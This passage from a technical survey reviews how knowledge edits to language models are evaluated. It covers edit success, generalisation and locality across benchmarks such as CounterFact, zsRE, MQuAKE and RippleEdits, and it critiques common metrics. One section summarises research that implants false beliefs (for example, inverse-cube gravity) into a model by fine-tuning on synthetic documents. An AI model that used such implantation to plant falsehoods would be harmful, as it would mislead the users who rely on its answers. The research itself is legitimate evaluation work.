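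A likely reason is that the editing objective rewards only the tokens of the new answer, so nothing teaches the model to stop after them. Running on is a different failure from not having the fact, but the judge is instructed to mark repeated answers incorrect, so a model that writes "Röntgen" ten times gets the same score as one that names somebody else. Yang and colleagues also don't report how often the unedited models run on after a correct answer, so some of the loss may come from the models and not from the edits. A user would be unhappy with either failure, but the remedies differ, and a single pass rate doesn't show which one occurred.

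The test has since become more common, though its results still vary a lot with the prompt. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, applied it to 3,000 zsRE edits on the instruction-tuned Llama 3. Their own method fine-tunes the model while blocking changes that would affect its general abilities:

| Method | With a question-answering instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1% | 2.9% |
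| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| UltraEdit | 20.0% | 22.7% |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5% | 25.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% |
| CrispEdit, all edits together | 80.5% | 57.4% |
| CrispEdit, edits in sequence | 71.1% | 72.8% |

LocFT-BF ties with AlphaEdit when the instruction is there and falls far behind when it isn't.

### Does the answer hold up?

A long answer can also state the new fact, retract it, and end with the old answer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes one such output, which the paper's judge scored 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. A test that checked only the first few words would have counted it as a success.

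This is easier to see in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *CRANE* (2026) tested such models on questions about images. One edit labelled a picture of a Mexican university library as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit counted as a success under teacher forcing, but the model's reasoning contradicted it. The paper calls this "Spurious Success", and its stricter score requires both the right answer and reasoning that relies on the new fact. This score is useful for catching contradictions, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer.

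Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, went further by challenging the model. They inserted 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer with what it really believed. In others, they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

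AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Stating the claim in a system prompt worked until someone challenged the claim. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the claim usually held up, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

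AlphaEdit was at some disadvantage, because Slocum and colleagues implanted whole stories and had to split them into single-sentence edits for it. Resistance to challenge is also an odd goal when the implanted fact is false, since a model that reconsiders and rejects inverse cube gravity is reasoning well. Users do need that resistance when the edit is a true correction. A model updated with the new president's name shouldn't go back to the old one because someone asks "Are you sure?"

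### Choosing between the old answer and the new

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, used a multiple-choice test. For 1,000 zsRE questions, they offered Llama 3 the answer it had given before editing and the answer that the edit inserted. In some versions it could also say that it was uncertain. They scored the same edits in the usual ways too:

| Score | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
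|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token match, teacher forcing | 45.7% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Exact match, free generation | 18.1% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 58.5% |
| Judge | 34.0% | 84.4% | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Chooses the new answer | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |

After editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit, the model wrote the new answer in most cases but chose it only slightly more often than before the edit. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance" and conclude that the old knowledge remains. Three of them also developed UltraEdit, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

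Each of these scores should be compared with the one in the unedited column. Under teacher forcing, Llama 3 scores 45.7% before any edit, so UltraEdit's 89.9% is a gain of 44 points. The scores can also differ on the direction of an edit's effect. On Qwen2.5, UltraEdit matched 74.2% of answer tokens, yet the old answer remained about 1,450 times as probable as the new one (the geometric mean, from an average log-probability gap of 7.28).

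One objection is that choosing an option is a different skill from recalling an answer, and the data partly support this. Even without editing, the model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time, so its choice matched its own earlier answer at most 66.3% of the time.

The wording of the test also affects the result. Across several templates, the unedited model chose the new answer in 38% to 41% of cases when given two options, and in 50% to 51% when an "uncertain" option was added. RLEdit's gain of eight points and UltraEdit's gain of four are smaller than the difference between these two formats. Gu and colleagues write that both methods fell below the unedited model, but the rates in the table are slightly above it.

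How each edit works may also explain part of the gap. AlphaEdit changes what the model retrieves at the subject's name, which appears in the multiple-choice question too. UltraEdit computes its update at the position where the answer begins. In the multiple-choice test, a list of options comes before that position and the correct output is a letter, so the edit may have little effect on this test.

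Still, the reply only partly defends RLEdit and UltraEdit. AlphaEdit gained 46 points on the same questions, so the test can detect an edit. People also often ask models to compare options, so an edit that works only when the model writes out the answer is of limited use. The low scores are good evidence that these edits depend on the form of the question, but weaker evidence about what remains in the model's memory.

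AlphaEdit's result was also fragile when the prompt included a short passage supporting the old answer. The edited model then chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model given the same kind of passage. Models normally follow text supplied in the prompt, but the edit seems to have made this one more responsive to it.

### Do edits rely on shortcuts?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that an edited model may pass the usual tests without using the meaning of the new fact. They compare editing to adversarial attacks, such as a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda that makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. Both methods rely on finding a small change that produces a chosen output. Neural networks contain many shortcuts that allow this, and the usual editing objective doesn't rule them out. The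 usual tests don't detect them either, because they include no questions to which the new answer would be wrong.

Liu and colleagues therefore added the word "not" to the test sentence. One edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the sentence ends in "is not". They also did the reverse, training the edit on the "is not" sentence and testing with "is". The table shows how often Llama 3 produced the edit's target after MEMIT had made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. MQuAKE is a dataset designed for questions that need several facts.

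| Dataset | Edit with "is", test with "is" | Edit with "is", test with "is not" | Edit with "is not", test with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

The other eight methods behaved similarly. This is less surprising given that all nine belong to the ROME and MEMIT family, whose keys contain no information from the words after the subject. Later layers would have to combine the new value with the "not", and the search for that value doesn't test whether they do.

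However, the experiment has a serious gap because Liu and colleagues don't show how the unedited model completes the negated sentences. Language models often handle negation badly, and an unedited Llama 3 might well continue "is not" with "French". If so, the edit replaced one fact with another and left an existing weakness in place. The claim that every method collapses on every dataset is also too strong, because on Wiki-CounterFact all nine methods produced the target after "is not" in less than 9% of cases on Llama 3.

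Their other test is more convincing. They turned each new fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit's success rate on Llama 3 was 95.6% when the model had to complete a sentence, but 76.5% when it had to judge the statement. MEMIT's rate fell from 98.2% to 64.6% on Llama 3 and from 93.4% to 37.3% on Qwen2.5.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) leaves out facts that the unedited model already called true, because the editor would otherwise get credit for them in a yes-or-no test. But "true" was always the right answer, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. Including the old facts, which the edited model should call false, would have exposed this.

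The low scores show that many edits don't carry over from completing a sentence to judging one. The shortcut argument could explain this, but so could a milder explanation, that the model has adopted the new fact but applies it to too narrow a range of prompts. It is hard to distinguish the two explanations from outputs alone.

### A test of edit success to run

A practitioner who wants to know whether an edit has worked can combine the most useful parts of these studies:

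1. **Test the unedited model first.** Run every prompt below on it, and set aside facts for which it already gives the new answer. Without this baseline, UltraEdit's 37.3% on the multiple-choice test would look like partial success.
2. **Use two prompts per fact.** One is the bare edit prompt and the other is the format that users will see, with its instructions or chat template. Report the results separately.
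3. **Let the model write and stop by itself.** Don't supply any part of the answer. Set a generous length limit, and record how often the model reaches it.
4. **Sort the answers into four groups.** These are correct, correct but repetitive or rambling, correct at first but later contradicted, and wrong. A judge model can do the sorting at temperature 0, which keeps its verdicts stable.
5. **Check the judge by hand.** On 200 answers rated by people, *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* found that a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with them in 90% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. A 7-billion-parameter judge managed only 63% to 76%, worse than a plain text search.
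6. **Ask the model to choose.** Offer the old and new answers in both orders. Do the same for some facts that the model knew and nobody edited, pairing each with a plausible wrong answer. The score on those facts shows how well the model chooses when it does have the knowledge.
7. **Ask for true or false.** Present the statement with the new answer and the one with the old answer, and count the edit as successful only if the model gets both right.
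8. **Challenge the answer once.** Ask the model to check it again, and count how often it returns to the old one.

About 500 edits are enough for a first decision, since they give a margin of error of at most 4.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Computing time is no obstacle. For 1,000 facts, Gu and colleagues needed 1.8 minutes for free generation and 0.9 minutes for the multiple-choice test on one graphics card. The judge would have taken almost 11 hours to grade the answers one at a time, but they ran 100 requests in parallel. Teacher forcing took three seconds, so it is useful for catching failed edits while tuning a method, as long as nobody reports the result as edit success.

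## Testing whether the edit generalises

A model that now answers "Rome" to the edit prompt may still treat the Eiffel Tower as a Paris landmark in every other question. Four kinds of question test this:

| Demand | Question after the edit | Correct answer | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | In which city would a visitor find the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | Recognise the same question |
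| Reversed question | Which tower by Gustave Eiffel's company stands in Rome? | The Eiffel Tower | Get from the new answer back to the subject |
| Consequence | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | Change a second fact about the tower |
| Multi-step question | Which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Tiber | Combine the new fact with one it already knows |

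Papers usually count consequences and multi-step questions together as portability.

### Why the paraphrase score is easy to pass

The usual measure of generalisation on CounterFact is the paraphrase score, the share of reworded prompts for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a paraphrase score of 99.5% after editing layer 5 of GPT-J with ROME. With the same set-up, the model answered only 16.1% of two-step questions correctly.

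The score is high partly because rewordings usually keep the subject's name, which largely determines ROME's key. "Gazi University is headquartered in" therefore produces almost the same key as the original prompt. Templates and language models tend to generate rewordings of this kind unless the test's designer asks for more varied ones.

The ranking is also lenient. When He and colleagues edited layer 20 instead, the paraphrase score was still 73.0%. But when GPT-J had to write the answer to a reworded question from another dataset, it succeeded only about 30% of the time. The change of dataset may explain some of that gap.

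Reversed questions are much harder for this kind of edit. The edited matrix returns a new value for the tower's key, but a question about towers in Rome doesn't contain the tower's name, so nothing triggers the edit. The reversed fact would need its own edit with Rome as the subject. MALMEN's edits, which don't come from ROME's formula, also failed on reversed questions.

### RippleEdits and its six criteria

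Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use "ripple effect" for all the other facts that an edit should change. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria:

| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The tower is in Italy, because Rome is in Italy |
| Compositionality I (continue from the new answer) | The river in the tower's city is the Tiber |
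| Compositionality II (arrive from another subject) | The landmark named after Gustave Eiffel is in Rome |
| Subject aliasing | The "Iron Lady" is in Rome |
| Preservation | After Prince gains a new sibling, Tyka Nelson is still his sibling |
| Relation specificity | The tower's height is unchanged |

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of subject-relation-object triples. For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote a rule for working out each new answer. They then generated questions for 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects.

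They scored only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. Even so, the edits to GPT-2 XL did badly on most criteria. These are averages over the three groups of facts:

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
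| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

*ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the most challenging category. The ROME and MEMIT results here are consistent with that, but it was MEND's best category. Every method handled subject aliasing easily, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting. But many aliases share words with the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does with "Prince", so this result is little evidence of how the methods handle aliases that don't, such as "Iron Lady".

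Logical generalisation was harder for edits to popular subjects. In GPT-J, ROME's score on this test was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, perhaps because a famous subject has more related facts to update.

In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5%. It avoided answering in 45%, with text such as "a mystery", and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. So an edit often damages the model's knowledge of related facts without updating it. Putting the new fact in the prompt after "Imagine that" beat ROME on LLaMA by 29 points on average.

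### MQuAKE and its errors

*MQuAKE* (2023) focuses on multi-step questions. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer to who is married to the prime minister. Each case is a chain of two to four Wikidata facts, at least one of which is edited. One part of the dataset uses invented changes and another uses 1,868 real changes over time. Most papers test on a sample of 3,000 invented cases.

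According to He and colleagues' summary of the original results, edited models recalled the new facts accurately but often failed the multi-step questions that depended on them, even though a model passed a case if it correctly answered any one of three wordings of the question. Under this lenient rule, a model with a 10% chance of answering each wording correctly would pass 27% of cases if the three chances were independent. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) therefore also reports accuracy per question. *PokeMQA* (2023) is stricter in another way, since it gives credit only if every intermediate answer is right. This check works only for methods that write out the steps.

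The dataset had serious errors. *DeepEdit* (2024) reported that when all 3,000 cases are edited together, edits from other cases make 998 of the supposedly correct answers wrong. For example, one case edits the nationality of the actor Kamal Haasan, while another relies on his original nationality. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the figure and found that the number of affected cases falls to 14 when 100 cases are edited together, and to zero when they are edited one at a time.

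Some questions are faulty even when cases are edited one at a time. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. One case should ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three wordings ask about Mohler's own religion. A model could handle an edit to his employer perfectly and still not need it to answer. Zhong and colleagues rewrote the questions with Llama 3.1 405B and corrected the conflicts. The original dataset's maintainers also released a corrected version of the 3,000 cases in September 2024. Scores from before these corrections, especially for large batches, aren't comparable with later ones.

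### HalluEditBench: correcting real mistakes

Most edits in both benchmarks insert a false fact into a model that knew the true one. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen et al., 2024) started from the model's own errors. It turned Wikidata facts into questions, kept the ones that a model answered wrongly, and sampled about 2,000 for each of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each model therefore scores 0% before editing, whereas Llama 2 already scored between 37% and 61% on three older datasets.

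They compared seven methods on five scores. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning that trains on the whole new answer, and "fact in prompt" means that the new fact comes before the question, without worked examples:

| Score | What it measures | Did best | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Correct answer to the original question | GRACE, then fact in prompt | Both fine-tuning variants that change one layer |
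| Generalisation | Rewordings, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions | Fact in prompt | GRACE, which fell below the unedited model |
| Portability | Questions with up to six steps | Fact in prompt, by a small margin | Most others, which fell below the unedited model |
| Locality | Unchanged answers to other questions about the subject | FT-M and fact in prompt | The other five, all below 40% on Llama 3 and Mistral |
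| Robustness | Keeping the answer through ten turns of "you are wrong" | ROME and MEMIT, on Llama 3 and Mistral | GRACE and fact in prompt |

No method leads on every score. GRACE has the highest edit success but is among the worst on two other scores. It probably comes first because it has stored a key for the same question that measures edit success. FT-M scored almost 100% on the older datasets but only about 60% here on Llama 2 and Mistral.

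A portability score means little without the unedited model's score beside it, because the unedited models got some multi-step questions right even though they had the first fact wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the final answers. A wrong fact can also lead to the right answer by luck. For example, a model that places a building in Milan when it is in Rome will still get the country right.

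### Why the consequences don't follow

A database can work out the Eiffel Tower's country from its city, so changing the city changes both. A language model may have learned "the Eiffel Tower is in France" from thousands of sentences instead of deriving it from "Paris". ROME's search for a value optimises only for the word "Rome", so the value it finds doesn't have to encode "Italy" as well.

In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by changing the search. They collected facts about the new answer that were already stored in the model, averaged the hidden states those facts produced, and added a penalty for straying from that average. For an edit that moves the tower to London, the stored facts would include that Big Ben is in London. In GPT-J, ROME's portability rose from 32.4% to 37.0%, while its paraphrase score stayed at 99.5%. Across three models, the gains for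 single edits were 2.0 to 5.7 points. Making the edited fact resemble stored facts therefore helps, but most of the problem remains.

The order of the layers is another obstacle. To answer the river question in one pass, the model has to get from the tower to Rome in its earlier layers and from Rome to the Tiber in later ones. If the edit is in a late layer, "Rome" arrives after the model has passed the layers that look up rivers. He and colleagues call this "hopping too late", and tested it by moving ROME's edit to different layers of GPT-J:

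| Layer edited | Correct when the edit changes the first fact | Correct when it changes the second fact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |

The first column is weak evidence by itself, because late edits also failed on simple rewordings. The second column is more convincing, because accuracy rose with depth even though the model's answers to direct questions about the edited fact got much worse. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) similarly concludes that models look up the second fact in deeper layers, where the usual edits leave the old version in place.

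If so, inserting the fact at several depths should help. He and colleagues put copies into six layers between 5 and 20, which raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. Accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8% for edits to the second fact but fell slightly for edits to the first. However, the share of neighbouring facts that stayed correct on CounterFact dropped from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's writing became repetitive.

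In these experiments, the model had to answer immediately. A model that first writes "The tower is in Rome" can then process that sentence starting from the bottom layer, so the order of the layers matters much less. Scores on multi-step questions therefore depend heavily on whether the prompt allows written reasoning.

### ACE: editing both ends of the chain

ACE, which Yang and colleagues based on their chain of query and value neurons, still edits weights. It ranks the feed-forward layers by how much their neurons contribute to multi-step answers. It then edits the top value layers using multi-step prompts, followed by the top query layers. It computes the weight changes with PMET, a variant of MEMIT.

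They tested it on MQuAKE cases that the unedited model could already answer, with worked examples and written reasoning in the prompt. The columns for one and four edits show how many facts in the chain changed:

| Method | GPT-J, average | GPT-J, one edit | GPT-J, four edits | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 35.0% | 44.5% | 5.1% | 28.8% |
| MEMIT | 38.6% | 64.3% | 8.2% | 18.7% |
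| PMET | 37.0% | 49.3% | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| ACE | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.3% | 58.2% |

The paper's headline gains of 9.44 and 37.46 points compare ACE with PMET. Over the best baseline for each model, the gains are 7.9 and 29.5 points. On GPT-J, ACE trails MEMIT by 19 points when only one fact changes, and its advantage comes from chains with several edits.

The baselines also look weak. ROME's edit success on GPT-J was 64.2% in the same paper, whereas He et al. got 100% on CounterFact with the more lenient ranking score. A method that fails on the direct question will usually fail on the longer question too.

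Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of skipping the most important layers. Skipping the top two value layers in Qwen3 reduced multi-step accuracy from 58.2% to 34.7%, but edit success also fell, from 99.4% to 71.9%, so some of the loss is ordinary edit failure. Skipping three query layers reduced accuracy by 13 points, with a smaller fall in edit success. A comparison with other layers at similar depths would show whether ACE benefits from its neuron scores or just from editing across a wider range of layers, as He and colleagues did.

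### EchoEdit: working out the consequences outside the model

The highest recent scores on both benchmarks come from a method that leaves the weights alone. Shi, Huang and colleagues, in *EchoEdit* (2026), work out an edit's consequences in a separate graph of facts:

1. They take the part of Wikidata within a few steps of the edited fact, and add related entities that the language model names from memory.
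2. The model writes a rule in plain language, stating which facts in the graph to update, add or remove.
3. A small planning model, trained to imitate GPT-4o, splits the user's question into single steps.
4. For each step, the system gets one answer from the graph and another from the language model with the edit in its prompt. If they disagree, another component picks the one that fits the edit better.

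The test on invented changes used the corrected 3,000 MQuAKE cases:

| Model and method | MQuAKE, invented changes | MQuAKE, real changes | RippleEdits, popular | RippleEdits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 7.1% | 45.3% | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 7.4% | 43.6% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DecKER (next best) | 58.2% | 81.7% | 46.8% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, EchoEdit | 68.6% | 89.4% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
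| Qwen2.5 7B, EchoEdit | 52.1% | 74.8% | 44.2% | 38.9% |

EchoEdit outscored nine other methods on every test except real changes with Qwen2.5, where EditCoT led with 75.3%. The RippleEdits scores can't be compared with those from 2023 because Cohen and colleagues had filtered out failed edits and facts the model hadn't learned. The high scores on real changes may also be partly due to Llama 3.1, which is newer than the dataset and could have learned many of the changes in training.

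EchoEdit's score on invented changes fell from 68.6% to 32.8% without the graph, to 51.3% without the rules, and to 56.5% without the planner. The graph matters most, but it comes from Wikidata, the same source as both benchmarks, so it supplies the missing facts in nearly the form the test questions need. Zhong and colleagues had already warned that many methods rely on peculiarities of MQuAKE. A test on facts from a source other than Wikidata would be more convincing.

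Even EchoEdit's best results come from a question-answering system built around an unedited model. The system calls the model several times for each question, and the model on its own still answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

### How much a test can fairly demand

Some consequences follow from an edit no matter how the change came about. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, the tower is in Italy. Others depend on how the change came about, which the edit doesn't specify. This is the ambiguity that Hase and colleagues described. Cohen and colleagues, for example, move Rome from Italy to France and list the language spoken in Rome among the facts that should change. The Colosseum would then be in France, but Romans would probably still speak Italian if the border had simply moved.

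Their rules for families have the same difficulty. Under one rule, siblings have the same mother, so an edit that gives Prince a new sibling could change who his mother is. Yet their example of relation specificity expects his mother to stay the same. Either choice is defensible, and Prince and the new sibling could also be half-siblings.

EchoEdit leaves such choices to a language model. In the paper's example, the graph starts with the false entry that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and the edit corrects his birthplace to Hawaii. The generated rule then changes his nationality from Kenyan to American. The result is true, but the reasoning is unreliable, since people can be citizens of a country they weren't born in. If an edit gave someone an invented birthplace, the same rule would also change their nationality, even though that wasn't part of the edit.

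A low score on such items may mean only that the model made a different reasonable assumption. Benchmark designers can avoid much of this problem by using real changes and corrections, as HalluEditBench and parts of RippleEdits and MQuAKE do, because they can then check what else is true against the world. For invented facts, they could score the consequences that hold under every interpretation separately from those that depend on their own rules.

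## Testing whether other knowledge is unchanged

Locality is naturally a comparison between the model before and after the edit. The survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as how often the edited model still gives the dataset's answer, counting only questions for which the original model already gave that answer. Most papers skip this filtering and check the edited model's answers directly against the dataset.

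### The two customary scores

On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues compare the old answer $o$ with the new answer $o^*$ for each neighbouring subject $s_n$. For the edit that makes English Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the neighbours are other French speakers, such as Montesquieu and Léon Blum. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbour prompts for which

$$P'(o \mid s_n, r) > P'(o^* \mid s_n, r),$$

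where $P'$ is the edited model's probability. Montesquieu passes if "French" is more probable than "English". He also passes if the model now answers "Spanish", as long as "French" stays ahead of "English".

Each zsRE record gives only one answer to its unrelated question, such as "Hugo Weaving" for who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge*. Locality is the edited model's accuracy on these questions. Meng and colleagues defined it this way for MEMIT, and papers usually measure it by counting matching tokens under teacher forcing. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) and *MuEdit* (2026) still score zsRE against the dataset's answers.

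Neither score uses the unedited model's answer. If the original model's answer was the wrong actor and the edit leaves that answer unchanged, it still counts as a failure on zsRE. If an edit happens to correct a wrong answer, the locality score goes up, as UltraEdit's did.

### CounterFact+ and questions closer to the edit

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the Louvre then made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" too, and made related words such as "Vatican" more likely. They call these "loud facts". CounterFact's neighbour prompts don't mention the edited subject, so they are unlikely to reveal wrong completions like the one about Obama, and comparing two answers can't show that related words have become more likely.

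Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edit in front of each neighbour prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". These are the neighbourhood scores after single edits:

| Method | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% | 78% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 79% | 54% | 71% | 38% |
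| ROME | 79% | 33% | 76% | 14% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 77% | 32% |

On the original prompts, ROME and MEMIT seem to leave other knowledge almost unchanged. Part of the drop on CounterFact+ comes from the prompt, since even the unedited GPT-J scores 20 points lower when the text starts with a false statement about Darrieux. The fair baseline for GPT-J is therefore 63%, and ROME is 30 points below it. Fine-tuning did best, but this version handles rewordings poorly, so some of its locality may come from a weaker edit.

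Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, added questions about the edited subject itself. They made single edits to GPT-J and again counted how often the true answer was more probable than the inserted one:

| Test | Example after moving the tower to New York | No edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | The Louvre Museum is located in | 82.4% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
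| Neighbour, with the edit stated first | Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in | 62.0% | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| Another fact about the subject | The color of Eiffel Tower is | 79.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% |

The results in the last row are by far the worst, probably because the keys in ROME and MEMIT hardly depend on the question about the subject. Wang and colleagues traced much of the error to attention heads that attend too strongly to the edited subject. When they restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the inserted answer fell by 54% on one of the two failing tests and by 90% on the other.

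### What the model said before the edit

Wei Liu, Haomei Xu and colleagues examined the customary scores themselves in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026). They first put 2,000 locality questions from each dataset to an unedited Llama 3 8B and had a second model, GPT-5 nano, judge whether its answers agreed with the dataset's. They then scored the agreeing and disagreeing questions separately:

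| | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where Llama 3 agrees with the dataset | 33% | 51% |
| Exact match on those questions | 0.5% | 35.7% |
| Customary score on those questions | 40.6% | 97.6% |
| Customary score where Llama 3 disagrees | 37.6% | 81.2% |

So for two-thirds of the zsRE questions, the customary test checks whether the edit preserved an answer that the model never gave.

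The last two rows show a more serious problem with the score. On zsRE, token match is only three points higher for facts that Llama 3 can recall than for facts it can't. Teacher forcing explains this, because a model given "Massachusetts" can predict "Institute of Technology" for almost any question about where someone works. The CounterFact comparison has a similar weakness, because a common or fluent answer can score higher than a rarer one even if the model has no information about the subject. Llama 3 passed 81.2% of the questions it had answered differently.

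Exact match fails in the opposite direction, for example by rejecting "MIT" when the dataset has the full name.

### KL divergence and top-k overlap

Wei Liu and colleagues drop the dataset's answers and compare the two models directly. Both read the same question, and the comparison uses their probabilities for the next token, $P$ before the edit and $P'$ after it. The first measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

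$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}.$$

It is zero if the edit changed nothing and has no upper limit, so a value like 0.4 is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. They therefore add a measure that runs from 0 to 100%. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ most probable tokens before the edit and $S'_k$ the set after it, then

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k}.$$

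With $k = 1$, this is the share of questions on which the most probable next token is the same as before.

Suppose the prompt is "The Louvre is in the city of", the edit has moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the model knows only six words. The table compares two possible edited models with the original:

| Next word | Before the edit | Edited model A | Edited model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
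| London | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Lyon | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Rome | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Berlin | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Madrid | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| *Neighbourhood comparison* | | Pass | Pass |
| *Top-1 overlap* | | 100% | 0% |
| *Top-3 overlap* | | 33% | 100% |
| *KL divergence* | | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The original model's top three answers are Paris, London and Lyon. Model A's are Paris, Rome and Madrid, so one of the original three remains. Model B keeps all three but ranks London first as the Louvre's location. It still passes the neighbourhood comparison because it ranks "Paris" above "Rome". The KL divergence is the same for both models, although only model B would give a user a different answer. Top-1 overlap is the easiest of these measures to relate to what users see, and the others show changes lower in the list.

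Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already used KL divergence in this field. They found that, on GPT-J, it rose about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT from CounterFact to CounterFact+. Their values are around 0.00001, probably because the code averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing, as the formula does, so only the ratios are useful.

### Varying the protection of old knowledge

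If a locality score works, it should respond when an editor protects old knowledge less. MEMIT has a setting for this, the weight $\lambda$, which is usually 15,000. Wei Liu and colleagues varied it from 1.5 million down to 150, a factor of 10,000, and made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 at each setting:

| λ | CounterFact, neighbourhood score | CounterFact, same top token | zsRE, token match | zsRE, same top token |
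|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% | 42.2% | 56.0% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 74.3% | 43.1% | 38.4% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

In layer 4, the average change to the output for old keys on CounterFact grew about 2,900-fold from the strongest protection to the weakest. The usual scores, including exact match, varied by only 2.5% to 5% of their possible range. Agreement with the unedited model on the top token varied by 26% of its range on CounterFact and 71% on zsRE. These spreads include the unedited model, which agrees with itself by definition. Among the edited models alone, agreement varied by 21 points on CounterFact and 53 on zsRE.

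On zsRE, token match is lowest for the unedited model, which should score highest, and highest at $\lambda = 15{,}000$, where more than half of the top tokens have changed.

The CounterFact score is better than the paper suggests. Kendall's $\tau$ between this score and the size of the internal changes was 0.87, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and about 0 means that they are unrelated. So the score ordered the settings almost correctly, and its main flaw was low sensitivity. It was more sensitive on other models, covering 9% of its range on GPT-2 XL and 17% on Qwen2.5. The top-token measure had a $\tau$ of 1 on all three models and both datasets.

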